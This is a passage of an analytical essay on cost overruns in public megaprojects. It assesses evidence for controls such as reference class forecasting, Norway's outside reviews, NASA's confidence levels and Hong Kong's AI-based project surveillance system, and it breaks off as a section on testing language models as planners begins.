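An inquiry into a failed project almost always finds an ignored warning, but an inquiry into a successful one would too. About three in four projects in Britain's central portfolio had a Red or Amber rating in March 2026, so an investigator who picked one at random would probably find an official warning on file, whether or not the project later went wrong. To learn whether warnings predict trouble, someone would have to follow projects with and without them.

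The comparisons in the reviews are informal too. Stewart contrasts HS2 with Crossrail, the east–west railway under London, which had two public sponsors and so some protection from politics. He also considers HS2's project representative too small, with about six full-time staff. Crossrail's had five for a much smaller railway, yet Crossrail opened more than three years late and billions over budget. The Thames Tideway sewer, which Stewart cites more often, had private investors and an expert board that spent three days reviewing the cost estimate. But it was smaller and simpler, and its design was far more complete at the start, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

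Hindsight also changes how people read a warning. Lord Berkeley's estimates have proved much closer to the present forecast than those ministers relied on, but his panel had examined his case at length and dismissed it. The Cabinet Office review accepts that there were good reasons to doubt his methods, and that some of the later increases had causes he had not identified. In January 2020, a minister had one dissenter with a questionable method and a panel that disagreed with him, and could not have known which would prove more accurate. The same review does not blame officials for failing to foresee the cancellation of the later phases, because it considers that doing so would be hindsight bias.

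It is easier to make recommendations than to show that they work. HS2 Ltd and the department have accepted 124 recommendations from four external reviews and had completed 45 by February 2026. Stewart complains that the number of reviews distracted HS2 Ltd, but also asks for more assurance after contracts are signed. Both points can hold if someone coordinates the reviews. Only before-and-after studies of such controls, which the next section covers, can test whether they reduce the cost of the railway.

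The Stewart and Cabinet Office reviews of HS2 also do not establish whether the people who produced the 2012 and 2013 figures believed them. Stewart looked mainly at the years since 2020, and the government removed the whole chapter on the main civil engineering contracts from the published version of his review as commercially confidential. The Cabinet Office review concentrated on the years after 2018 and expressly excluded the question of why the estimates had been so wrong.

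## Before-and-after studies of controls on public projects

To find out whether a control works, researchers need to compare projects that had it with projects that didn't. But governments tend to impose a new rule on every large project at once, often after a scandal, so researchers must compare new projects with old ones and work out what else changed in the meantime.

The average overrun shrinks when projects get cheaper, but also when the baseline goes up. Suppose a ministry budgets 100 for each railway and each costs 140. If it starts budgeting 135, the average overrun drops from 40 per cent to about 4, but taxpayers still pay 140 per railway. The higher budget may still be useful, since a ministry that sees 135 might decide not to build.

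### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting needs only the estimates and final costs of past projects. Suppose engineers estimate that a new tunnel will cost 1.0 billion. The forecaster looks for similar finished projects whose estimates were made at the same stage of planning. Say there are ten, and their final costs differed from their estimates by −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 35, 50, 80 and 150 per cent.

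The forecaster then works out the percentage to add to the new estimate, called an uplift. Half of the ten projects overran by 15 per cent or less and the other half by 25 or more, so the midpoint is 20 per cent and the P50 budget is 1.2 billion. Eight of the ten overran by 50 per cent or less, so the P80 budget is 1.5 billion. The average overrun was 36.5 per cent, for an average outcome of 1.365 billion. The average is well above the P50 figure because of the worst projects. Without the one that overran by 150 per cent, the average overrun would be 24 per cent.

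A minister with one tunnel can choose between P50 and P80 according to how much an overrun would hurt. A funder of many projects needs to budget for the average cost, because it pays for all of them. If ten such tunnels are built and their overruns match the past ones, they will cost 13.65 billion in total. Ten P50 budgets provide 12.0 billion, which is 1.65 billion too little even though half the tunnels stay within budget. Ten P80 budgets provide 15.0 billion, which ties up an extra 1.35 billion, almost enough to build another tunnel at the average cost. The funder does better to give each tunnel its P50 budget and hold 1.65 billion centrally.

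In the textbook version, the forecaster also judges where the new project belongs in the distribution. This lets the forecaster account for the tunnel's geology, but it also lets a promoter argue that the tunnel belongs at the cheap end.

### Britain's compulsory uplifts

Britain made the method compulsory in 2003, for Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million. To measure the effect, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 British transport projects that were approved after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost over 100 million dollars each. On average, they cost 5 per cent more than the budget in force when the government approved construction. In 2002, the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 earlier public projects for the Treasury and found an average overrun of 38 per cent.

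The two groups are not very alike. Mott MacDonald looked at large public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which overrun much less than railways. Park couldn't build a matching older group because British departments discard such records after about six years. Park also counts only the cost growth that came after a project was fully designed, and accepts that much of the growth comes earlier. Eliasson's Swedish projects, measured from a similarly late point, overran by only 4 per cent. Park's sample also leaves out projects that ministers cancelled or that were still under way in 2019, such as Crossrail, which Parliament approved in 2008 and which opened in 2022.

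The uplift may explain most of the improvement. Flyvbjerg and COWI's 2004 guide recommended adding 15 per cent to a road estimate to reach a P50 budget. Park's roads overran their budgets by 4.7 per cent on average. If all those budgets included the 15 per cent, the roads overran their original estimates by about 20 per cent, which is also the average overrun that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found for roads in 2002. In that case, British roads still cost about a fifth more than their engineers expected, but the government had started to budget for it.

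Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones from the same years. The American budgets came from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random costs for the parts of a project thousands of times and adds them up. These budgets were meant to be enough for 70 per cent of projects, but only 53 per cent stayed within them. For the British projects, the target was 50 per cent and the result was 62 per cent. The American shortfall is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that simulating a plan's own parts misses much of what goes wrong.

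The evidence that British budgets were better is less firm. After raising them to P70 for a fair comparison, Park finds an average underrun of 4.7 per cent, against an American overrun of 7.7 per cent, and calls the difference significant. But that depends on a one-sided test. In a two-sided test of the same figures, chance alone would produce so large a gap about 6 per cent of the time. The errors in British budgets also varied more, with a standard deviation of 40 points against 27. As in the student tutorial experiment, using past records seems to have corrected the average without making individual forecasts more accurate.

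Park wanted to settle a disagreement between Kahneman and Flyvbjerg about reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg expected it to help little where politics was the main reason for low estimates. Kahneman told Park that it should also work against deliberate understatement, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because it bypasses the promoter's judgement. Park concludes that Kahneman was right, but the data can't really settle the question, because a fixed uplift corrects the average whatever caused the low estimates, until promoters respond by submitting even lower ones.

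### Denmark's signals, and the case against uplifts

In January 2009, the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the signalling on the country's railways. Rail Net Denmark, the public body that runs the tracks, had set the budget by reference class forecasting. Themsen (2019) reports in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* that Rail Net Denmark admitted late in 2015 that the work was harder than expected, and that its chief executive, its finance chief and the programme's director soon resigned. Over the next two years, their successors announced that the project would use up its entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

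A P80 budget should prove too small one time in five, so one failure can't refute the method. The reserve was also modest, at 18 per cent of the grant. Flyvbjerg's railway data suggest adding 40 per cent to an estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, though the comparison is loose because signalling is not the same work as building a railway. Themsen argues more generally that no technique can remove bias from estimates, because people with a stake in the project always produce them. This applies to reference class forecasting too, since somebody has to decide which past projects count as similar.

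Accuracy tests have mostly favoured reference class forecasting. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects a final cost from the money spent and work done so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the one being forecast, and the test covered a single construction project.

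*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of the method and found broadly positive results with many exceptions. Among 420 Turkish public buildings, for example, it gave the best forecasts before the design was done, but simple regression did better afterwards. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing reason to adopt it, because the road agency's existing estimates were already good. Park points out that most earlier studies calculated what the method would have forecast for projects that were already finished. Such studies can test the method's accuracy, but not how promoters behave once they know it will be applied to their projects.

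**Choosing the class**

The choice of past projects can change the forecast a great deal. If the tunnel's promoter persuades the forecaster to exclude the two worst of the ten projects as special cases, the P50 budget drops from 1.2 billion to 1.125 billion, and the average outcome from 1.365 billion to about 1.17 billion.

Even honest forecasters have trouble choosing which past projects to compare with a new one. A broad class such as "roads" provides plenty of data, but from projects that may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class may hold too few projects to be reliable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable. Nobody has finished a fusion power plant, so forecasters have to use data from other novel and complex projects. The stage at which an estimate is made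 also matters. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* added separate data for estimates made at the strategic outline and outline business cases, whereas the 2004 uplifts had relied on a single stage.

**Budgets that get spent**

A project team with a reserve will tend to use it. If the managers of the ten tunnels each received a P80 budget and spent all of it, eight tunnels would cost 1.5 billion each and the other two 1.8 billion and 2.5 billion. The total would be 16.3 billion, 19 per cent more than if the managers had spent only what they needed. Two in ten would still overrun, so the waste would not show up in the overrun figures.

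**Gaming**

Sponsors who know that an uplift will be added can lower their opening estimates to offset it. The funder can respond by updating the reference class, since the lower estimates will produce larger overruns and therefore larger uplifts. But the larger uplifts also apply to honest sponsors, whose projects then look more expensive than they are. Those sponsors then have a reason to lower their estimates too.

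Cantarelli and colleagues also doubt that funders will accept uplifts as large as those the data support. Adding 68 per cent to a railway's budget would cut the chance of an overrun to 10 per cent, but few treasuries would agree to it. The Treasury's guidance allows smaller uplifts for projects that manage their risks well, but the reviewers found no statistical basis for deciding how much smaller they should be.

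A higher estimate saves money when it stops a bad project, but the evidence that higher estimates do this is mixed. One retrospective study applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using it would have prevented some loss-making dams but also rejected dams that turned out to be worth building, and the portfolio overall would have been no better.

### Norway's outside reviewers

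Norway adopted its scheme in 2000, after a government study found that 8 of 11 large projects had run over budget. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025) describes the current version, in which state investments expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner (300 million for digital projects) must pass two outside reviews. The first takes place before the government chooses a concept, such as a tunnel instead of a ferry, and checks whether the need is real and the alternatives are serious. The second takes place before the Storting, Norway's parliament, approves the funding, and checks the cost estimate and the management plan.

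The agency that will build the project doesn't choose its reviewers. According to *The quality assurance scheme*, a guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the Finance Ministry has contracts with seven groups of consultants. The sponsoring ministry buys each review from one of them, in cooperation with the Finance Ministry. Consultants who have worked on a project may not review it. The reviewers make their own analysis of the cost uncertainty and recommend a budget. They stop work if the documents aren't good enough. The later review normally takes two to five months, compared with 5 to 15 days for a British gate review. The consultants have some reason to keep the sponsoring ministry happy, since it will buy reviews again, but the Finance Ministry is also their client and has no stake in the project.

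The scheme normally gives the agency a target at P50. Parliament approves a larger total, normally P85 minus the value of a list of cuts the project could make if money ran short. So the agency can't treat the whole reserve as its own, which partly answers the objection that budgeted money gets spent.

*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compared 18 large road projects from before the quality assurance scheme with 22 from after it. All had estimates of roughly 500 million kroner or more, the scheme's threshold at the time.

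| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from approved budget | +13 per cent | −11 per cent |
| Share over budget | 72 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Standard deviation | 22 points | 17 points |

The difference is too large to be chance, but a rise in budgets of about 27 per cent relative to costs would produce it without making any road cheaper. Odeck and colleagues conclude that the road agency now systematically overestimates costs, and that its estimates are no more accurate than before. That is a little unfair to the agency, because a P85 budget is meant to be large enough for 85 per cent of projects. The new budgets were slightly too small by that standard, since 27 per cent of projects went over budget instead of 15 per cent.

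The reviewers' own estimates exceeded the final cost by 3 per cent on average, and the agency's by 11 per cent. This is weak evidence that outsiders estimate better, because the statistical support is marginal and the reviewers had the agency's documents when they made their estimates.

A comparison with smaller roads helps rule out other causes. Roads below 50 million kroner overran by about 11 per cent both before and after 2000, so Norwegian estimating had not improved for roads of every size. But all roads above 100 million improved, including many too small to need a review. Odeck and colleagues attribute this to good habits spreading from the reviewed projects. The improvement could also reflect other changes at the roads administration, which had begun using probabilistic estimates in the mid-1990s and had been under pressure from auditors. A sharper test would compare projects just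 above the threshold with those just below.

Later studies cover more than roads. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, finds that 94 projects cost on average 4.4 per cent more than their P50 targets and 4.8 per cent less than their approved P85 budgets. The target was met by 41 per cent of projects and the budget by 74 per cent, both a little below the intended 50 and 85 per cent. Overruns were still far less common than nine in ten, although the projects behind that figure had no P85 reserve. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) finds similar cost results for 111 projects, but they finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their budget and their deadline. The paper also warns that some large projects now under construction are in trouble.

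An underrun can also come from building less. Norway's public building agency, Statsbygg (2026), reports that 15 of the 16 projects it finished in 2025 stayed within budget. One of them, the first stage of Oslo's new government quarter, came in more than 2 billion kroner under, but in 2022 politicians had moved parts of that stage into later ones, and the cost of those parts will have moved too.

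Parliament's vote is a late baseline because costs can grow for years before it. To address this, the current rules have the government set a P50 target early and require a log of every significant change, its cause and who decided it. The scheme also has large gaps. State companies that build railways and some of the main roads arrange their own reviews of cost estimates, and the scheme doesn't cover hospitals or the electricity grid.

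### NASA's confidence levels and the Department of Energy's gates

NASA used to budget its missions at figures that had about a 20 per cent chance of being enough, according to Bitten (2017). The agency began to write probabilistic estimates into its rules in 2006, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Since 2009, each large project has had to calculate a joint confidence level, the probability that it will meet both its cost and its schedule. NASA now budgets projects at a 70 per cent confidence level and funds them at 50 per cent. Managers who approve a budget below the 70 per cent level must justify it in writing.

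*The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* (Lang, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) compared science missions from before and after the changes and found that cost and schedule growth had fallen. Budgeting at a higher confidence level would by itself produce that fall. In the class of ten projects above, the budget is 1.0 billion at 20 per cent confidence and 1.35 billion at 70 per cent. Raising the budget from the first figure to the second cuts the number of overruns from eight to three and the average overrun from 36.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, though every project costs the same.

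There are signs of this in NASA's own figures. *The Efficacy of NASA's Joint Confidence Level Policy* (Prince, 2019) lists an early estimate, a baseline and a final cost for a set of missions. On average, the baseline was 27 per cent above the early estimate, and the final cost was 3 per cent below the baseline. OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from an asteroid, went from an early estimate of 516 million dollars to a baseline of 779 million and finished at 649 million, 17 per cent under budget but 26 per cent over the early estimate. This is still an improvement for Congress if it relies on the baseline, but people had probably committed to the mission at the early estimate.

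The policy hasn't prevented very large overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025), a yearly assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, covers 53 major projects that had finished development since 2009. Most avoided significant overruns, but three caused almost half of the total overrun. GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management* put average cost growth in 2014 at only 3 per cent, excluding the James Webb Space Telescope. By July 2026, GAO's *NASA* (2026) put the combined overruns of the 18 projects in development at nearly 4.7 billion dollars. A confidence level covers only the risks that the project team has listed and priced, so it leaves out any the team missed. An uplift based on past projects would include some allowance for surprises that nobody listed.

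The US Department of Energy, which builds laboratories and cleans up old nuclear weapons sites, relies more on gates. Its projects pass five "critical decisions", from agreeing that there is a need to starting operations. The department fixes the baseline at the third, after preliminary design and a review by people from outside the project. It aims to finish nine projects in ten within 110 per cent of that baseline. Congress's auditors took the department's science office off their list of high-risk programmes in 2009, and in 2013 narrowed the department's remaining entry to contracts and projects of 750 million dollars or more. This suggests that the process works better on ordinary projects than on megaprojects. But the auditors judged management and did not compare final costs with and without the gates, and the science office's laboratories may be easier to build than a nuclear waste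 treatment plant.

### Hong Kong's cost-review office

Hong Kong set up a central office in 2016, now called the Project Strategy and Governance Office, to look for savings in public works. Lin reports in *Hong Kong saves HK$190 billion from 540 public works projects* that the deputy financial secretary credits the office with saving almost HK$190 billion (US$24 billion) on more than 540 projects over nine years. That is about HK$350 million per project.

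The claim comes from the government that runs the office, and there is no group of unreviewed projects for comparison. The saving is normally the difference between what a department asked for and what it got. Suppose a department expects a road to cost 100, asks for 120 because it knows the office will cut something, and gets 105. The office records a saving of 15, but the road still costs 100. Some of the savings are probably real, since removing an unneeded basement or simplifying a structure saves money. The deputy financial secretary noted that the city had dropped from third to tenth in an international ranking of construction costs since 2020, but a city can also drop because costs rose faster elsewhere.

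### Who pays for the overrun

The incentive models described earlier predict that promoters will be more careful if they must pay for overruns. Britain tried this with the Private Finance Initiative, under which private firms raised the money for a public project, built it and took on much of the risk of overruns. Mott MacDonald found an average overrun of 1 per cent on 11 such projects, against 47 per cent on 39 conventional ones, and attributed the difference to the transfer of risk and the careful preparation that private finance demanded. In Park's later sample, the average overrun was 9 per cent on 8 privately financed projects and 4 per cent on 31 conventional ones. Both samples include so few privately financed projects that one bad result can change the average substantially, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

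Private investors carry very little of the risk of rising costs at Sizewell C, the nuclear power station under construction in eastern England. It should cost between £40.5 billion and £47.7 billion and be fully operational in 2039 at the earliest. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), published in October, works out who would pay if the cost reached the top of that range. Electricity customers could face £9.8 billion in extra charges during construction, then another £12 billion across the 60 years the station is due to run. The private investors would have to put in an extra £30 million, or about £1 for every £240 of the £7.2 billion difference between the two ends of the range. They also expect annual returns of more than 10 per cent.

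The investors hold most of the shares, and the government relies on its representatives on the company's boards to protect the public. The committee doubts that these representatives will always have enough influence, or that the investors have strong enough reasons to keep costs down. Under the earlier model, the people with the most control would lose almost nothing from an overrun.

The government says these were the best terms it could get. No comparable nuclear station anywhere has finished on time and on budget, so investors who bore the full risk would have asked for much higher returns or refused to invest. It also expects private shareholders to improve how the project is run, and notes that the design is 85 per cent the same as that of Hinkley Point C, which is already under construction. Nobody will be able to check these claims against a final cost for more than a decade.

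### A market on a deadline

Most of these controls depend on somebody asking the right people what they expect. A prediction market pays those people to reveal their expectations. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 euro if, say, a project finishes by its deadline. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 30 per cent. An engineer who knows a component is late can profit by selling the contract, without telling a manager.

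In the late 1990s, Gerhard Ortner ran a prediction market among staff at Siemens in Austria on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The price correctly indicated that it would not, while the company's ordinary planning tools still forecast that it would finish on time.

This was one project and one yes-or-no question, so a random guess had an even chance of being right. A trader who has bet on a delay also has a reason to cause one, and a project whose staff all know each other may have too few independent traders for the price to be informative. Managers can ignore a price as easily as a report. Still, the market gave an early warning without relying on the project's managers to pass it on, the step where bad news about HS2 got lost.

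### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the controls by how well the evidence supports the claim that they reduce overruns.

| Rank | Control | Comparison | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway's outside reviews and two-level budgets | 18 large roads before, 22 after, with small roads as a check | From 13 per cent over budget to 11 per cent under | Larger budgets |
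| 2 | Britain's compulsory uplifts | 50 mixed projects before, 39 transport projects after; 68 American projects | Average overrun from 38 to 5 per cent | The uplift itself, a late baseline, more roads |
| 3 | NASA's 70 per cent rule | Science missions before and after | Less growth after the baseline | Higher baselines |
| 4 | Passing overruns to private investors | 11 private and 39 conventional projects, later 8 and 31 | Far better at first, slightly worse later | Tiny samples |
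| 5 | US Department of Energy's gates | Auditors' judgement over time | Fewer parts of the department rated high-risk | Easier projects |
| 6 | Prediction market at Siemens | One project, against its planning tools | Correct warning of a delay | Luck |
| 7 | Hong Kong's cost-review office | Requests before and after its own review | 190 billion Hong Kong dollars claimed | Inflated requests |

Norway provides the strongest evidence because researchers compared like with like, used smaller projects to estimate what would have happened without the scheme, and have since followed about a hundred projects to completion. But the scheme combines independent reviewers with large reserves and a lower target for the agency, and researchers can't tell from the data how much each contributes. A country that adopted only the independent reviewers might not get the same results.

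Britain's uplifts and NASA's rule clearly improve budgets, which is most of what a finance ministry needs to know what it is committing to. Their effect on costs is unproven, and there is no good evidence that any of the seven controls makes projects cheaper. In principle, the reviews in Norway and Hong Kong are the most likely to lower costs, because their reviewers also look for things to leave out.

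The bottom of the ranking is its most debatable part. One trial at Siemens is very little evidence, but it ranks above Hong Kong's 540 projects because someone could check the market's forecast against the outcome.

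## Computer forecasts built on the records of past projects

Reference class forecasting normally compares a project with its predecessors once, before approval, but Hong Kong repeats the comparison every year during construction. Its Development Bureau, which oversees all the city's public works, has run a Project Surveillance System since 2018 to spot projects whose spending looks unusual. According to the bureau's *Overview of Hong Kong construction cost and prevailing cost management measures* (2024), the system draws on about 600 projects from the past 20 years.

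The method relies on the fact that construction payments usually start slowly, speed up when the main work begins and tail off towards the end, forming an S-shaped curve. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Britain's Association for Project Management, the system's builders expressed each year's payments as a percentage of the project's final cost and of its originally planned cost. The final cost of a live project is unknown, so its comparison has to use the planned cost. The builders found that spending follows a different pattern on buildings taller than 150 metres than on lower ones, and that the pattern for other works depends on whether they are expected to take more or less than six years.

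A project gets a coloured flag based on where its spending falls among similar past projects. A project at the 95th percentile, for example, has spent more than 95 per cent of them did.

| Flag | Position among past projects | Share of past projects | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Below the 5th or above the 95th percentile | 10 per cent | Senior leaders, at regular meetings chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) |
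| Amber | 5th to 30th, or 70th to 95th | 50 per cent | Heads of the works departments |
| Green | 30th to 70th | 40 per cent | No special action |

If today's projects spend like their predecessors, the thresholds will put about 20 of 200 live projects in red and 100 in amber, however well their managers are doing. Department heads will therefore spend much of their time reviewing ordinary projects.

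Sorting projects into percentiles is ordinary statistics, although APM calls it AI. The next version uses a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the many numbers in a formula. It forecasts a project's final cost from its percentage progress, its planned duration and the share of the approved budget already spent.

### A red flag after one year

APM illustrates the system with a project that was due to take three and a half years. After one year, or 29 per cent of the planned time, the project had spent only 1 per cent of its budget. On a textbook S-curve it would have spent about 20 per cent. The system gave it a red flag, although the project team expected spending to catch up later.

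The neural network put the likely final cost at 5.1 billion Hong Kong dollars. APM gives two figures for the budget, 5.2 billion and 4.0 billion. The forecast is 2 per cent below the first, which would leave delay as the only worry, and 28 per cent above the second. APM treats the forecast as a reason to intervene, which fits the lower figure better. Both figures could be right if the higher one includes reserves, since Hong Kong's approved estimates contain a contingency and an allowance for price rises. In that case the network was forecasting that the project would use nearly all of its reserves.

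Payment records can't explain why spending is slow. The work may have started late, the contractor may be slow to send bills, or the job may be cheaper than planned. But the flag at least requires someone senior to ask why early on. At this point the government had spent only about 50 million dollars, so it could still change course.

### Testing the headline figures

APM reports that the system correctly forecast red-flag overspending 69 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for flags assigned at random. Random flags are a very weak comparison, because overspending is rare in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Measures to enhance and uplift the performance of public works projects* (2025), a government paper for legislators, reports that only 15 of the 575 projects approved over ten legislative sessions needed more money, or about 3 per cent. Someone who never raised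 a flag would be right about 97 per cent of projects but would miss every project that needed more money.

It is also unclear whether the 69 per cent is the share of red flags that proved right or the share of overspending projects that got a flag. The two can be very different. If 15 of 500 projects are going to overspend and the system flags 50, including 10 of the 15, it catches two thirds of the overspending projects, but four out of five flags are false alarms. The thresholds suggest that the figure is the share caught, because if 5 per cent of projects get a red flag for high spending and only 3 per cent overspend, at most 60 per cent of those flags can be right.

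That argument depends on what counts as overspending. *AI in Action* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), the paper that presented the system, puts the share of Hong Kong projects that overrun their budgets at 10 per cent. The government's figure of 3 per cent is lower partly because it includes projects still under construction, which have had less time to overrun.

The number of cases must also be small, since 3 per cent of 600 projects is 18. If the system caught 69 per cent of 18 overspending projects, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 85 per cent. Even 46 per cent is far above 3 per cent, so the flags do contain information, but the 69 per cent figure doesn't show whether they add anything to what an experienced official would have noticed.

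A fair test must also use projects that weren't used to build the system, and APM doesn't mention whether this one did. Training and test data can easily overlap with Hong Kong's records, which cover a combined 2,700 years of construction. A project that lasts five years supplies five yearly records with the same final cost. If four are used for training and the fifth for testing, the network may reproduce the cost it was trained on instead of forecasting it. The safest test holds back whole projects, preferably the most recent ones, because the system will have to forecast future projects from past ones.

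**The 8 per cent error**

APM also reports that the neural network's forecasts of total cost across the portfolio were within about 8 per cent. Errors on individual projects partly cancel out in a total. If 25 equal-sized projects each had a typical error of 40 per cent, too high as often as too low, their total would typically be off by only 8 per cent. The reported 8 per cent therefore doesn't help much in deciding which project to rescue.

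A simple rule of thumb would be a harder test for the network than random flags. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, 510 projects with settled accounts cost 173 billion Hong Kong dollars in total, against approved budgets of 193 billion. The budgets were about 12 per cent too high, and multiplying each one by 0.9 would have given the total cost to within 1 per cent. This rule requires knowing the ratio in advance, but the ratio seems to be stable. The previous year's figures, which cover many of the same projects, give 0.89. The network's 8 per cent comes from a different set of projects, so the comparison is rough, but if the network can't beat this rule, it has learned only that Hong Kong's budgets are usually too high.

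Generous budgets may also explain the savings. APM credits the AI tools with improving the bureau's budget allocations by 10 per cent and saving nearly 1.5 billion euros a year across more than 500 projects. But Hong Kong's projects have long cost about 10 per cent less than their budgets, so the bureau could have found much of that saving by releasing money that projects were never going to spend. Releasing this money makes it available for other projects but doesn't reduce what any project costs.

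Later results also don't settle whether the flags work, because a red flag will look like a false alarm if senior officials step in and prevent the overspending. To measure the flags' effect, the bureau would have to leave some flagged projects alone, which no government is likely to do, or compare projects just above and just below a threshold.

### The comparison with earned value

In a comment on APM's article, reader Ian Heptinstall said the system's variables look much the same as those of earned value management, and asked how the two compare. Heptinstall added that the two cases in the 2022 paper include actual costs but not the planned costs or earned values (the budgeted cost of the finished work) needed to compare them.

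The methods can disagree sharply. Suppose the estuary tunnel has spent 0.26 billion of its 1.3 billion budget, or 20 per cent, after a year. Similar past tunnels had also spent 20 per cent by then, so the tunnel gets a green flag. But if the crews have finished only work budgeted at 0.13 billion, that work has cost twice its budget, and the simplest earned value forecast doubles the final cost to 2.6 billion. A system that looks only at payments would miss this, because slow progress and high prices cancel out in the spending figures. The neural network's progress input could reveal the problem if it measured finished work, but in APM's example "29 per cent complete" only means that 29 per cent of the planned time had passed.

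Earned value depends on someone's judgment of how much work is finished, and that person is usually part of the project. Payments are harder to misreport because the money has left the government's account. In this respect, Hong Kong's payment data are better than the data in Britain's Early Warning System, which relies partly on project owners' own ratings. A funder that tracked both payments and projects' own assessments would learn most from the projects where the two disagree.

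### What outsiders have tested

The people who evaluated the system also helped build it. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that developed the AI tool with the bureau, published the white paper version, *AI in action* (2022), which reports that the forecasts are as accurate as the best human cost estimates. One co-author, Ricky Lau, is now the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), who chairs the meetings on red projects. The results may still be right, but their involvement makes an outside test more valuable.

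Zurlo (2025), in *Looking for recent insights or updates on the OGP Hong Kong AI-PSS*, asked an online forum of cost engineers whether anything newer than the 2022 paper existed. The only reply came from a consultant who had found nothing.

Research on similar methods has to work with small samples. The Dynamic Scheduling Library, a collection of real projects, has supplied 181 for comparisons of neural networks with earned value. Holding back a fifth of them would give a test set of 36. A method that is right 70 per cent of the time would usually score between 55 and 85 per cent on 36 projects, so a ten-point gap between two methods could easily be luck. *Improving Cost Contingency Estimation in Infrastructure Projects with Artificial Neural Networks* (Sing, Ma and Gu, 2025) estimates how large a reserve a project needs, which is a different question, so it doesn't test Hong Kong's flags.

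Hong Kong's public works contracts have also changed since most of the system's records were made. *Recent Consultancy Projects*, a page from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes a review of the system, needed partly because spending patterns differ between contract forms and hospitals need their own curve. According to the Development Bureau, the share of public works contracts using the New Engineering Contract form rose from 22 per cent in 2017 to 75 per cent in 2023. One version of this form reimburses the builder's costs and shares any saving or excess. Of more than 620 New Engineering Contracts, only about 100 had final accounts by mid-2024. The system therefore judges many new projects against old ones with different payment terms.

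The way budgets are set has changed too. Since September 2020, departments have, where practicable, invited bids before asking the legislature for money, so that the approved budget reflects the price offered. If this makes budgets tighter, spending 60 per cent of a budget will no longer mean what it did in the older records.

### Compulsory AI on public works

In March 2026 Hong Kong made some use of AI compulsory on its public works. The Development Bureau's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) covers consultancies worth more than 15 million Hong Kong dollars and works contracts worth more than 30 million (about 4 million US dollars) that departments put out to tender from 1 June 2026. Clients must write the requirement into the contract and check the contractor's AI proposal against a list of approved uses. A senior official can grant an exemption, for example if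 AI would seriously disrupt the work or the project has little technical content.

The pilot projects behind the circular used AI to improve designs, search for information and check documents, and the circular's measure of their success is time saved. The circular is not about forecasting overruns. In these uses AI helps contractors and consultants, whereas the surveillance system works for the funder. Faster design could reduce overruns if it lets engineers finish more of the design before construction starts, something HS2 failed to do. It could also just get an underpriced project to the legislature sooner. The first contracts under the rule are only about six months old, too new to show either effect.

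### What past records can and can't correct

The surveillance system addresses one problem seen in the experiments, that people neglect past outcomes even when they know them. It compares each project with earlier ones every year, whether or not the project team wants it to, so officials don't have to remember how those projects went or decide whether this one is similar. It also reports bad news more directly. A red flag in Hong Kong goes to a meeting of senior officials, whereas HS2's warnings passed through the company's managers and board papers.

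The system can't improve the choice of projects, because it analyses payments, which begin only after approval. If the government picked a project because its estimate was accidentally low, the system can only report the resulting overrun. Fixing this would require better original estimates or cancelling some of the projects flagged early.

Megaprojects are the hardest case for these forecasts because so few have finished. Hong Kong's 510 settled projects had an average budget of about 380 million Hong Kong dollars, or 48 million US dollars. The 575 approved projects averaged about 1.9 billion Hong Kong dollars, five times as much, partly because small projects finish first. The 15 that needed more money asked for an average of 3.3 billion each, more than eight times the average budget of a settled project. *AI in action* reports, as a pleasant surprise, that the AI needs very little data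 to forecast well. That may be true of ordinary drains and schools, but a small set of records contains few disasters to learn from, and rare disasters account for much of the money.

**Whose figures**

Payment records are harder to skew in a project's favor than progress reports, but project teams still influence them. A team requests its budget, proposes the planned duration and can affect when bills get paid. A team that knows slow spending triggers a red flag can hurry some payments. If it proposes a schedule of just over six years, its road will be compared with slower projects. A generous budget also makes overspending less likely, and once generous budgets are in the records, the system treats them as normal.

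A green flag therefore means that a project's spending is typical for Hong Kong. The Development Bureau acknowledged in 2024 that the city still had the highest construction costs in Asia.

Other governments would find the system hard to copy. Thian (2025), in *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations in the public*, quotes a bureau official who calls having a single bureau over all public works a "structural benefit", because it can collect every department's data in the same form. Park found that British departments throw away such records after about six years, less time than many megaprojects take to build.

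## Tests of language models as planners

Hong Kong's forecasts come from payment records, whereas a language model learns from text, which may well contain more project plans than final accounts. Researchers have mostly tested whether these models plan optimistically by asking them about their own work, because a computer can record within minutes what a task actually took.

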